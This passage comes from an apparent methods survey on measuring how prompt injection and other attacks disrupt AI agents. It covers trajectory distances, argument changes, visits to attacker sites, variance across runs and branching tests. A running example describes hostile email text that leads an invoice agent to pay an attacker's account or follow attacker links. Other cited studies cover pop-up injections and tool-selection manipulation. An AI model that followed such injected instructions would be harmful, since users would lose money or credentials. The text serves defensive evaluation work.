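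Jaccard similarity also treats a lost tool and a gained tool alike, while the two set differences show which tools were lost and which were gained. The detour run lost the vendor check (B \ A) and gained the link (A \ B). A *recall-style distance* counts only losses, |B \ A| / |B|, which here is 1/5. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) uses a distance of this type to compare a coding agent's changes with a verified repair, because agents often add harmless extras such as comments or nearby cleanup. If the agent reproduces the whole repair and adds m extras, the recall-style distance is 0, while the Jaccard distance is m / (|B| + m).

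That reasoning doesn't carry over to injection tests, where an extra action may be the attack itself. An agent that makes all five usual calls and then forwards the invoice to the attacker has a recall-style distance of 0. Evaluators should report both missing and added actions, because missing actions are better evidence of disruption and added ones are better evidence of compromise. Liu and colleagues define their attack using both, requiring the attacked run to include every skill from the clean run and at least one additional legitimate skill. This comparison needs only the two runs, not an ideal path, but their definition also requires the agent to complete the task both times.

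### Order and frequency

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of calls into the other. To get from the benign run to the detour run, replace "check vendor" with "open link" and insert a second "open link", which makes two edits. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a score between 0 and 1:

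d = edits / max(n_a, n_b) = 2/6 = 0.33

Edit distance reflects order, repetition and length, but it can exaggerate harmless reordering. If the agent checks the vendor before it opens the invoice, the two sequences are again two edits apart. Both runs have five calls, so the score is 0.40, higher than for the detour. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that adds input validation to a login form, sometimes starting with the user interface and sometimes with the server. They report separate scores for the order and the mix of actions, so readers can tell when only the order changed.

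Simpler ways of comparing sequences go wrong more easily. Lassiter and Bent list a *plan adherence* score, the share of positions at which the agent's action matches a reference plan. With the benign run as the plan, the detour run scores 2/5, because the second "open link" pushes "pay" and "confirm" out of position even though the agent made both calls. *COGENT* (2026), a study of agents that simulate human users, compares two sequences only up to the length of the shorter one. An agent that took the usual five actions and then forwarded the invoice would be at distance 0 from the benign run, so the paper recommends considering the distance alongside trajectory length and outcome.

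Knowing how long a difference lasts can also help. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) defines *cascade depth* as the number of consecutive steps after the first divergence that match no later step of the original run. The detour has a low cascade depth because the agent returns to "pay" after the two links. In the paper's tests, rewording questions with paraphrases or synonyms left the agent's first action unchanged, but from the second step onwards its written reasoning was 5.6–10.5 points less similar to the original than after layout changes. Comparing first actions, one of Bouchard and Chauhan's measures, would not have detected this.

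*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares how often the agent used each tool. Let P and Q be the shares of calls that went to each tool in the benign and adversarial runs, and M = ½(P + Q) their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all the tools and a share of zero contributes nothing. The result is between 0 (identical shares) and 1 bit (no tools in common). In the benign run each of five tools has a share of 1/5. In the detour run "open link" has 2/6, "check vendor" has 0, and the other four have 1/6 each. The first sum is about 0.30 and the second about 0.24, so the divergence is about 0.27 bits.

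*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log₂(P/Q), because it is symmetric and remains defined when the agent never uses some of the tools, as often happens under attack. In this example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in both directions because each run includes a tool that the other lacks. Readers also need to check whether a paper reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which *COGENT* uses. For the detour, the divergence is 0.27 and the distance is 0.52.

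Because the shares add up to 1, the divergence does not depend on the length of the run. An agent that goes through the whole benign sequence twice, and so pays the supplier twice, has a divergence and a Jaccard distance of 0, but an edit distance of 0.50. Pooling the counts from many tasks before computing the divergence can also hide changes. If an attack makes the agent skip the vendor check on one task and repeat it on another, the pooled counts stay the same.

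All these results depend on how finely the evaluator categorises the actions. *COGENT* sorts actions into eight physical classes, including clicks, scrolling and text entry. Suppose the invoice agent works through a screen, where the search is one text entry and every other call is one click. The benign run is one text entry and four clicks, and the detour run is one text entry and five clicks. The Jaccard distance falls to 0 and the divergence falls from 0.27 to about 0.001 bits, because opening the invoice and opening the attacker's link both count as clicks.

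### What the agent put into each call

In the payee-swap run, all the measures based on tool names read zero, because the only difference is in one argument of one call. Evaluators can find it by pairing each call with its counterpart and counting the arguments that changed:

argument change = changed arguments / arguments compared

If the arguments that matter are the payee and the amount, the payee swap scores 1/2 and the detour 0.

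Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, developed a more demanding measure. They studied agents that store harmless facts about a user's private life in memory and then misapply them to work tasks. In one example, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent sets a validation tool to "quick" instead of "comprehensive" before merging a large product catalogue. Comparing tool names would not reveal this change, because the agent calls the same tool with a different setting.

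For each of 105 scenarios, the researchers list the task-critical parameters P* and the values that would count as worse. They run the agent with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased ones. D_c is the set of critical parameters that move from their no-memory value to a worse one under condition c. A program applies these rules, so the score does not depend on a judge model's opinion:

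r_c = |D_c| / |P*| and Δ = r_biased − r_neutral

The eight models' rates, averaged over five trials per scenario, were 0.38–0.83 with biased memories and 0.05–0.12 with neutral ones. The neutral memories serve as a control, like the harmless edit in an injection test. The rates are worst cases, because the team refined the scenarios over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2.

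Counting changed arguments requires only the two trajectories and a decision about which arguments matter. Scoring changes *for the worse* also requires a list of bad values, which is already a partial outcome check. This list is easy to write for a payee but hard to write for the text of a supplier briefing.

Pairing the calls can also be difficult. If the agent pays the supplier correctly and then makes a second payment to the attacker, the first payment pairs perfectly but the second has no counterpart. Lassiter and Bent describe argument scores that cover only calls whose tool matches the answer key, so evaluators who use these scores need a separate count of unmatched calls.

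For arguments and messages in free text, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, compare the contents piece by piece. Their system consists of seven cooperating finance agents, which they run with and without tampering. If N⁰ and N are the sets of numbers in an agent's clean and attacked output,

d_num = 1 − |N ∩ N⁰| / |N ∪ N⁰|

Other scores measure whether the named entities changed (0 or 1) and how similar the wording is. Together, the scores detect a changed amount inside a paragraph without a model to interpret the text. But d_num compares sets of numbers without tracking what each number refers to, so swapping the amount and the invoice number would leave it at 0.

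### Loops, deviation and recovery

The measures so far treat the benign run as the standard. With a map of the acceptable routes, an evaluator can also tell whether a different step was a wrong turn or just another way to the goal. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, built such maps for GraceBench, a benchmark of 169 tasks in ten real Android apps. In each map the nodes are screens and the links are the actions that lead from one to another. For each task, the researchers extracted the part of the map in which the agent makes legitimate progress, including alternative routes. An AI evaluator then uses video of each step to label it as on path, stagnation (no meaningful change), deviation or recovery. The main measures follow from the labels:

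- *Deviation rate* is the number of deviation steps divided by all scorable steps, which exclude waiting and declaring the task complete.
- *Loop burden* is the share of steps that the agent spends in loops, counting only runs that contain a loop.
- *Recovery success* is the share of departures from the path after which the agent returns.
- *Recovery latency* is the number of steps from the first deviation to the return.
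- *Recovery ability* averages 1 / max(1, latency) over all departures, with 0 for those that never end in a return.

Suppose a similar map for the invoice task allows payment straight from the invoice. Two of the six steps in the detour run are then deviations, a rate of 0.33. The agent returns two steps after its first wrong turn, so its latency is 2 and its recovery ability is 0.5. The skipped vendor check does not count as a deviation. It lowers the *completion rate*, the share of required transitions that the agent made, only if the map marks the check as required. The payee swap has a deviation rate of 0 if all payment forms count as the same screen.

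In GraceBench, which contains no attacks, 663 of 1,294 successful runs (51%) still included at least one deviation or loop. A single deviation in an adversarial run is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence about the task outcome.

The recovery and loop measures are conditional, which makes them easy to misread. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate on GraceBench (64%) but the lowest recovery ability (about 0.45). Recovery ability covers only the occasions when an agent left the path, and a strong agent may leave it mainly where the task is hard. An attack that adds many short detours that are easy to recover from raises average recovery ability, even though more runs leave the path. Similarly, loop burden can fall when an attack adds many runs with short loops. Evaluators should report how many runs deviated or looped alongside these averages.

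Lassiter and Bent describe a cruder *loop rate* that requires no map. It is 1 minus the ratio of different actions to steps. The benign run scores 0 and the detour run scores 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. The measure works only if actions with different arguments count as different. Otherwise an agent that opens ten different emails in search of the invoice scores 0.9, as if it had been stuck repeating one action.

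### Visits to attacker pages

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, search logs for the attacker's web addresses to track how far an attack gets. They place innocuous-looking pop-ups on copies of ten websites, with buttons that lead to a fake sign-in page, a fake permission page or a malicious download. They then record three events:

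- *Diversion*: the agent reaches a page on the attacker's site.
- *Engagement*: the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts there. Scrolling and going back do not count, but a click on empty space does.
- *Compromise*: the agent types into the sign-in form, grants the permission or requests the file.

Each of the three measures is either yes or no for a run, and its rate is the share of runs with a yes. Page addresses, actions and server logs are enough to compute all three, so no judge is needed. If a defence raises an alarm, only what happened before the alarm counts.

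The diversion, engagement and compromise rates can differ a great deal. Diversion and engagement cover only the sign-in and permission attacks, because downloads start with a click on the pop-up and involve no landing page. Compromise covers all runs, so it can be higher than engagement. For example, with a detector called SnapGuard in place, an agent that works from screenshots alone reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the sign-in and permission runs. The agent never interacted with these pages, because SnapGuard flagged them before it could act. It was still compromised in 24.3% of all runs, and all of these were download attacks.

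These measures show the effect of an attack more clearly than general distances do, because an agent is very unlikely to visit the attacker's site in a benign run. But like the attack success rate, they don't measure whether the user's task was completed. The detour run counts as a diversion although the supplier got the money, and the payee swap isn't counted because it involves no visit to the attacker's site.

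### Refusals and changed answers

An agent can also respond to an attack by stopping. Rahman and colleagues measure this with d_block, which is 1 if exactly one of the two runs was blocked and 0 otherwise. A related score for decisions is 0 if both runs approve or both reject a request, 1 if one approves and the other rejects, and ½ otherwise. Both scores capture changes that a step count can miss, since a refusal may take as many steps as an approval.

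For tasks that end in an answer, Zhang and Guo measure how often the answer changes. If a_i is the agent's answer to question i and a′_i its answer to the altered version,

inconsistency rate = (1/N) Σ 1[a′_i ≠ a_i]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent's own original answer is the reference, so the evaluator needs no answer key. The price is that a change from right to wrong counts the same as a change from wrong to right. Numbers are easy to compare, but open-ended answers require a judge to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing.

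When an agent acts, its final message is a poor substitute for an answer because it is only the agent's own report of what it did. Bouchard and Chauhan compare final messages with a small language model that estimates the probability that one contradicts the other. This comparison would miss the payee swap, because "The October invoice is paid" doesn't contradict anything in the benign run. They also give a judge model two full trajectories and ask whether both reach the same outcome, not whether either outcome is correct. A good judge would detect the different account in the payee swap, and would also recognise that the detour and benign runs both paid the supplier.

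### Comparing the readings

The table gives the change from the benign run under each measure. The last column shows what the evaluator needs besides the two trajectories.

| Measure | Detour | Payee swap | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | +1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Jaccard distance | 0.33 | 0 | Nothing |
| Edit distance, normalised | 0.33 | 0 | Nothing |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.27 bits | 0 | Nothing |
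| Loop rate | +0.17 | 0 | Nothing |
| Changed payment arguments | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | A list of arguments that matter |
| Deviation rate | +0.33 | 0 | A reference path and someone or something to label steps |
| Diversion | Yes | No | The attacker's addresses |
| Contradictory final message | No | No | A model to compare messages |
| Different outcome, if the judge is right | No | Yes | A judge model |

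Later sections cover two other measures: an agent's agreement with the tools most of its runs use, and the irregularity rate in the StakeBench benchmark.

Combining the rows into one score can rank a run that paid the right supplier as more disturbed than one that paid the wrong supplier. If an evaluator averages the Jaccard distance, the normalised edit distance, the divergence and the share of changed payment arguments, the detour, which paid the right supplier, scores (0.33 + 0.33 + 0.27 + 0) / 4, or 0.23. The payee swap scores only (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.13. This happens because the first three measures are nearly the same, and none of them is affected by changed arguments.

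Different weights would reverse the ranking, but the score would not show which behaviour had changed. Rahman and colleagues combine their scores into a weighted average but also keep the separate scores, because runs with similar averages can fail in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues also average their reliability measures and advise practitioners to look at the individual ones. They exclude safety from the average because good behaviour in 99% of runs would hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

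Pooling different kinds of input has the same drawback. After matching edits for size, Zhang and Guo found that paraphrases and synonyms changed an agent's final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or an added irrelevant sentence. A single robustness score would have combined all five, making it impossible to recover the effect of the irrelevant sentence, which is the closest of them to an injection. The advantage of a composite score is that testing one number instead of ten makes a positive result less likely to occur by chance. An evaluator who wants that advantage should fix the weights before seeing any attacked runs.

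### Signed and unsigned differences

Unlike a distance, a change in the number of calls can be positive or negative, so changes can cancel out when averaged. Suppose the benign run always takes five calls. Under attack, the agent refuses after two calls in half of its runs and follows links for eight calls in the other half. Every run changed by three calls, but the average signed change is zero. The average size of the change shows whether the attack affected the runs at all, while the signed average shows only whether it made them longer overall.

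Signed differences work better when the evaluator has a specific harm in mind. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), the StakeBench paper, subtracts benign failure rates from attacked ones. Dabas and colleagues count only parameters that move to a worse value, so an agent that became needlessly cautious would score 0. Sneh and colleagues make an unsigned distance directional by measuring from the attacker's goal, in which the agent always picks the attacker's tool. If the agent uses five equivalent tools equally often, the divergence from that goal is 0.61 bits. Their attack raised the target tool's average selection rate on DeepSeek from 20.2% to 81.6%, and at 81.6% the divergence is 0.10 bits. A divergence between the benign and attacked runs would show that the agent's choices had shifted, but not whether they had moved towards the attacker's tool.

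The sign of the change in the number of calls does not show whether the agent's behaviour improved. An agent may make fewer calls because it refused the task or skipped a vendor check, and more because it followed irrelevant leads or carefully rechecked the account number.

Unsigned distances suit a first search for any effect because changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. But harmless reordering between two benign runs also adds to the distance, so the average stays above zero even when nothing is wrong.

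## Separating the attack's effect from ordinary variation

An agent asked to pay the October invoice in ten separate runs, each starting from the same clean mailbox, will probably not take the same steps every time. An evaluator needs to know how far apart these benign runs are from each other before attributing the distance between a benign run and an adversarial run to the attack.

### How much unchanged runs differ

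In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents resolve real GitHub issues and automated tests check the result. They used three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, producing 60,000 trajectories. An unchanged agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst passes through the benchmark.

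Results on individual tasks vary much more than those totals. With one of the harnesses, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so 37.4% of tasks would have both successes and failures.

Runs also diverge early, with the median first difference between two runs falling within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, the median was the fifth token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Temperature* sets how freely a model picks among the likely next tokens. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical. In practice, temperature 0 only delayed the median first difference to token 56, and success rates still varied.

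In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. If an evaluator had planted a hostile comment in the second run's files, the comment would not have caused the differences in steps and outcome. The point where two runs first differ also does not indicate an attack, since most runs diverge long before they reach any planted text.

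*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) reports similar variation in an experiment on whether feedback from a simulated user helps a web-development agent on its second attempt at a task. The feedback arrives only after a failed first attempt, so first attempts should have gone equally well with and without it. But 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on the first attempt in only one of the two configurations, although both used the same model at temperature 0. With a second model, the same happened on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%). The 11.5% is large relative to the first model's pass rate on first attempts, which was only 16–18%.

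Run-to-run variation does not fully explain these flips, although Yang and colleagues attribute all of them to it. The tasks come in sequences of 20 that build on one another, and an agent that fails a task twice forfeits the rest of the sequence. Feedback that helps the agent solve an early task therefore gives it first attempts at later tasks that it would otherwise have forfeited. The forfeits also mean that failing one task by chance can flip many results. In one project, all seven tasks that passed in the first configuration failed in the second. The cleanest evidence of run-to-run variation comes from projects where the feedback was off in both configurations. In one of these, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 50% to zero.

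Some of this variation is under the evaluator's control. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the sources by where they enter the system, and most of their categories have a counterpart in the invoice task:

| Source | Example in the invoice task | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The agent happens to open the attachment before the covering email | Fix the random seed, if the provider allows it |
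| Model serving | Other customers' requests in the same batch slightly alter the token probabilities | Usually nothing with a hosted model |
| Context | The prompt includes a memory from an earlier session | Freeze the memory and the prompt |
| Tools and environment | A mailbox search times out, or a new email arrives | Restore a snapshot or replay recorded results |

Recorded results cover only the calls the agent made in the recorded run, so there is no result to return when it makes a new call. The causes of variation that Yang and colleagues found in their logs, such as slow-starting servers and file listings in a different order, are also easy to overlook in advance. The comparison has to account for any variation that remains.

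### Distances within and between conditions

The remedy is to run each condition several times and check whether benign and adversarial runs differ from each other more than runs of the same condition do. It works with any of the distances between trajectories described earlier, such as normalised edit distance:

1. Run each task *n* times without the attack and *n* times with it, alternating the two.
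2. Compute the distance between every two runs of the same task. Take three averages: over pairs of benign runs (W_ben), over pairs of adversarial runs (W_adv), and over mixed pairs (B).
3. Compute the excess distance, E = 2B − W_ben − W_adv.
4. Shuffle the labels "benign" and "adversarial" among the runs of each task many times, and count how often the shuffled labels give an excess at least as large as the real one.
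5. Average E over the tasks, and resample whole tasks to get a margin of error.

Suppose mixed pairs of invoice runs are 0.42 apart on average, benign pairs 0.30 and adversarial pairs 0.34. Then

E = 2 × 0.42 − 0.30 − 0.34 = 0.20

The two runs in a mixed pair are 0.42 apart, but two runs under the same condition are already about 0.32 apart, so the attack adds only about 0.10. The excess is twice that, because the formula counts B twice.

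This is the formula for the *energy distance*, a standard statistic for comparing two samples. Its expected value is zero if the attack makes no difference, although the computed value can be above or below zero by chance in a small sample. The averages must leave out the distance from a run to itself, which is always zero. With five runs per condition, including those zeros would lower W_ben to 0.24 and W_adv to 0.27, which would raise the excess from 0.20 to 0.33 even though the runs are the same.

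W_ben and W_adv are worth reporting separately. If adversarial runs differ from one another much more than benign runs do, the attack has made the agent erratic, and the excess alone does not show this.

The excess is poor at detecting attacks that derail only a few runs. Imagine that the agent always takes the same route when the mailbox is clean, and that the attack sends a share *p* of runs down a completely different route, at a distance of 1. Then B = p, W_ben = 0 and W_adv = 2p(1 − p), so

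E = 2p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p²

If the attack derails every run, the excess is 2. If it derails one run in ten, the excess is only 0.02, which ordinary variation would easily hide. One wrong payment in ten would still be a serious problem, so evaluators should also compare simpler quantities that change in proportion to *p*, such as the share of runs that hit the step limit or end without a final message.

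### Chance, tasks and the number of runs

Step 4 is a *permutation test*. If the attack makes no difference, the labels are arbitrary, and shuffled labels should often give an excess as large as the real one. With five runs per condition, the five benign labels can be assigned in 252 ways. Swapping the two groups leaves E unchanged, so these give at most 126 different values. If the real labels give the largest value, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three runs per condition, there are at most ten different values, so the p-value for a single task cannot be below 0.1.

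Three runs can still be enough when there are many tasks. The evaluator shuffles the labels within every task at the same time and uses the average excess as the test statistic. Labels stay within their own task because an invoice run differs far more from a flight-booking run than from another invoice run, and those differences would hide the attack's effect. The test also can't distinguish the attack's effect from that of any other difference between the two groups, such as a model update between them, which is why step 1 alternates the runs.

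A small p-value is evidence that the attack changed behaviour on the tested tasks. To estimate how much it would change behaviour on other, similar tasks, the evaluator has to account for which tasks happened to be chosen. With 20 tasks, the evaluator draws 20 from the list at random, allowing repeats, averages their excesses, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is an approximate confidence interval. Ten runs of each task give 200 trajectories, but treating them as 200 independent observations would make the interval far too narrow. Related tasks should stay together in the resampling. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the natural unit to resample is the project of 20 linked tasks.

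Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs evaluators need to detect a change in success rate. The median standard deviation in their experiments was 1.5 points. With that much variation, evaluators need to run each agent through the 500-task benchmark 2 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, 9 times for a 2-point difference and 36 times for a 1-point difference.

Most injection tests are much smaller. With 50 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about √10 times as large, or 4.7 points, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 15 passes instead of 2. These figures are for success rates and cover only run-to-run variation on a fixed set of tasks. The noise in a behavioural distance may be larger or smaller, so it makes sense to estimate it from a few benign runs before deciding how many adversarial runs to do.

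### Flips in both directions

The same logic applies to outcomes when an evaluator can observe them. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, trained a small web agent to fill in forms despite injected notices. Seven versions of the agent attempted 150 tasks three times each without an attack, and three times each against each of three attacking models. Matching runs by agent version, task and random seed gave 9,449 pairs with a verdict on both sides:

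| | Good under attack | Bad under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Good without attack** | 48.9% | 29.1% |
| **Bad without attack** | 5.5% | 16.6% |

The success rate fell under attack from 78.0% to 54.4%, or 23.6 points. This is the net result of 29.1% of runs going from good to bad and 5.5% going from bad to good. The net figure is the estimate of disruption because it equals the change in the probability of success. Counting only the runs that went from good to bad would overstate the attacks' effect.

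The paper treats the 5.5% as a measure of run-to-run variation, but reverse flips understate that variation when an attack works, because the attack makes the second run less likely to succeed. For example, if an agent completes a task 80% of the time without an attack and 50% of the time with one, and the runs are independent, 40% of pairs go from good to bad and 10% go from bad to good. The net is 30 points, which matches the drop in the success rate. But two attack-free runs of the same task would flip 16% of the time in each direction.

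The attack-free runs give a better estimate of ordinary variation. The untrained agent completed 95 of the 150 tasks in all three of these runs and 22 in none, which leaves 33 with mixed results. If you draw two of a mixed task's three runs at random, one after the other, the chance that the first is good and the second is bad is one in three. So about 7% of this agent's attack-free pairs (33/150 × 1/3) would go from good to bad, and as many would go from bad to good. For the final trained agent, the figure is 6%.

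Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use the same four-way table to study a different kind of interference, a critic model that interrupts an agent when it predicts failure. If *p* is the failure rate without interference, *r* the share of failures that turn into successes and *d* the share of successes that turn into failures, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

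In the form-filling data, *p* is about 22%, *r* is 25% and *d* is 37%. A net change near zero can result from many flips in both directions that cancel out. The net change also depends on the agent's success rate before the attack. An agent that already fails 90% of its tasks can lose at most 10 percentage points, however destructive the attack.

In 13.4% of the good-to-bad flips, about 4% of all pairs, the agent took exactly the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed. In one example from Hashmi and colleagues, the agent clicked the submit button after an injected warning, saw a "Submission blocked" notice, and passed it on to the user. A distance based on tools and arguments would be zero for every such pair, but comparing the final messages or the pages the agent saw could detect the change.

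The 23.6-point drop is in judged success inside a simulated web. The model WebWorld-14B generated each new page in response to the agent's clicks, and a second model judged whether the task had succeeded. The simulator sometimes displayed values that the agent had never entered, and the judge sometimes accepted wrong sums. When the researchers ran four versions of the agent in a real browser without attacks, 36–52% of attempts succeeded in the simulation but failed the browser's strict check of the submitted form. They did not run the attacks in the browser or check that each task was still possible after the injection. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the flips. For example, if an injected warning led it to generate a page that rejected all submissions, no agent could have completed the task.

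The attacking models requested an injection in only 66.5–81.0% of their runs. Many "attacked" runs therefore contained no attack, which makes the estimated effect smaller. For the final agent, restricting the attacked runs to those with a requested injection widened the gap in success from 23.9 to 31.9 points. But this comparison is not like for like, because the attackers chose when to inject and the attack-free runs were not filtered in the same way. The estimate is also less precise because the 9,449 pairs are far from independent. Each attack-free run appears in three pairs, and 50 of the 150 tasks are close variants of eight originals.

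An average can understate an attack's effect when only some runs go wrong. The average number of actions per run rose from 7.41 without an attack to between 7.76 and 8.05 with one, an increase of at most 9%, while the share of runs that used all 12 permitted actions rose from 3.7% to between 13.0% and 17.3%.

### Branching from a saved state

Paired runs can diverge before the attack arrives, even when they share a seed. In the form-filling experiments, this could have happened in the turns before the injection, which came at a median of the second or third turn. An evaluator can remove this earlier variation by starting both runs from the same state, saved just before the injection.

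In the invoice task, the evaluator saves the agent's history and the state of the mailbox and payment system after the agent has asked to open an email but before it has seen the contents. The evaluator then restores this saved state repeatedly, starting a new branch each time and running it to the end. Half of the branches receive an email with a harmless note, and half receive one with the hostile text. Every adversarial branch is exposed to the attack, and nothing that happened before the exposure can contribute to the difference between the two groups.

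Hashmi and colleagues used this kind of branching to train their attackers, though not for the 9,449 pairs. They saved attack-free runs, resumed them at a chosen step with an injection in the next page, and rewarded the attacker for the share of successful runs that now failed. The resumed run kept the earlier history, the pending action, the remaining budget and the seed, but not the internal random state of the model servers. The two continuations could therefore differ even without the injection, and a run that had first succeeded by luck might fail when resumed. This is acceptable in training, which requires only a rough ranking of the attacker's attempts. Used as a measurement, it would exaggerate the damage, because it starts from successful runs and so can count only changes from success to failure.

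The solution is to branch several times *without* the attack as well. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, do this with a production customer-support agent, which they place among simulated users and apps. From each saved state *s* they run eight ordinary branches and eight for each perturbation, such as a misleading message or a failing tool. If V is the share of ordinary branches that succeed and V′ the share that succeed under a perturbation, the damage is

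ΔP = V(s) − V′(s)

The same branches also show how many extra turns the perturbation causes, which is a process cost.

In an earlier evaluation, judge models had passed every run of a task in which the agent checked whether a customer was eligible for a refund. But only three of eight *unperturbed* branches from the first saved state reached the goal. If an evaluator had compared one successful unperturbed branch with one failed adversarial branch from that state, the failure would have been very little evidence that the attack had an effect, because the estimated chance of failing without it was 5/8. That estimate is itself imprecise because it comes from only eight branches. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 14% to 69%.

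When outcomes are unobserved, the evaluator can compare trajectories after the branching point, using the same excess distance and permutation test and shuffling the labels among branches from the same state. The saved states should come from several benign runs, because an agent that reaches the hostile email after a long and confused search may react differently from one that finds it at once. Branching also requires an environment that the evaluator can restore, such as a test mailbox, which rules out most live systems.

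### Comparing the next action

Running every branch to the end takes a lot of compute, and the branches soon diverge for reasons unrelated to the attack. Comparing only one step takes less compute. The evaluator gives the model the same history with and without the hostile text and compares the probabilities of its next action.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use such a comparison to detect injections while an agent is working. If C is everything the model has in front of it, X one part of that context and Y a possible action, the *leave-one-out* influence of X on Y is

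Δ_X(Y; C) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C \ X)

where C \ X is the context with X removed. A positive value means that X made the action more likely. Suppose the hostile text raises the probability of paying the attacker from 0.01 to 0.60 and lowers the probability of checking the vendor from 0.80 to 0.20. With natural logarithms, its influence is ln(0.60/0.01) = 4.1 on the payment and ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.4 on the check. The payment figure is a sign of compromise. The fall in the vendor check is closer to what an evaluator of disruption is looking for, because the agent has become less likely to take a step that belongs to the user's task.

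Kim and colleagues divide each influence by the number of tokens in the action, so that long tool calls don't get extreme scores merely because of their length. In its basic form, their defence intervenes when a tool result has more influence on a sensitive action than the user's request does. Two of their shortcuts are less suitable for evaluation. They compute the probabilities with a smaller substitute model, which may not react as the agent does. They also remove a whole tool result at a time. If that result is an email containing both the invoice and the attack, removing it also removes the amount to be paid, so even a payment the attack didn't affect will seem to depend heavily on the email. An evaluator who planted the hostile sentence can remove just that sentence or, better, replace it with a harmless one.

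Many hosted models don't expose the probabilities of their actions. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar log-probability difference, but in practice it reruns the model on tool results rewritten to weaken anything that reads like a command, then checks whether an equivalent tool call still appears. One repeat may be enough for a defence that has to decide quickly. An evaluator can run the model 50 times with each version of the note and compare how often it checks the vendor, for instance 40 times out of 50 with the harmless note and 10 with the hostile one.

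He and colleagues also explain why the comparison must keep the agent's past actions fixed. If a second copy of the agent ran freely alongside the first, small, harmless differences in planning could build up until the two no longer matched. They therefore give the second copy the first one's action history at every step and change only the tool results. Even with the same history, the agent may issue two independent calls in one step one time and over two steps another, so a call that seems missing may only be late. They reduce this problem by instructing the agent to issue independent calls together.

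Holding the past fixed makes a single-step comparison precise but hides effects that are already part of that past. Suppose the agent reads the hostile email at step 3, writes in its notes that the supplier has a new account, and pays that account at step 6. Removing the email just before step 6 may barely change the probability of the payment, because the notes still contain the false account number. Kim and colleagues' defence deletes the injection and also blanks out the agent's later reasoning, which can lead the model to repeat the attacker's command if left in place. An evaluator can address the same problem by making the comparison at step 3, before the agent has written anything about the email. The comparison can also miss an effect when two emails contain the same instruction, because removing either one may change nothing, and each will then appear harmless.

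Branches have to run to the end to show the attack's effect, because comparing them at the moment of exposure misses whatever develops afterwards. The hostile text may leave the next action unchanged and affect the agent only when it fills in the payment form three steps later. A small change in wording can also grow into a different plan, as it did in the two coding runs that split at token 94. Or the agent may open the attacker's link at once, then recognise the mistake and pay the right supplier, in which case the large change at one step overstates the harm.

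## What a behavioural difference can logically imply about the result

A difference larger than ordinary variation shows that the attack changed the agent's behaviour. Whether it also shows disruption depends on how behaviour relates to the task outcome. If an attack barely changes the full trajectories, and a given trajectory leads to the same result with or without the attack, then it follows mathematically that the attack can barely change the success rate. But a large change in behaviour does not by itself imply harm.

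### An upper limit on the harm

Let P(τ) be the probability that a benign run produces the trajectory τ, and Q(τ) the probability that an adversarial run does. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event. An event is any set of trajectories, such as all those in which the agent opens a link:

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|

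The distance is 0 if every trajectory is equally likely in both conditions, and 1 if the two conditions have no trajectory in common.

Now suppose that the trajectory determines the task outcome, so that a fixed function f(τ) equals 1 for success and 0 for failure in both conditions. Success is then an event too, namely the set S of trajectories with f(τ) = 1. The gap for S cannot be larger than the largest gap for any event, so

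|P(S) − Q(S)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The inequality also holds if a trajectory succeeds only with some probability, as long as the attack does not change that probability.

Suppose the agent pays through the supplier's portal in 70% of benign runs and by bank transfer in 30%. Under attack, it uses the portal in 40% of runs, a bank transfer in 35% and a credit card in 25%. The total variation distance is ½ (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.30, so the success rate can fall by at most 30 percentage points. It falls by the full 30 points if only portal payments are correct, and stays the same if all three routes are acceptable and equally reliable.

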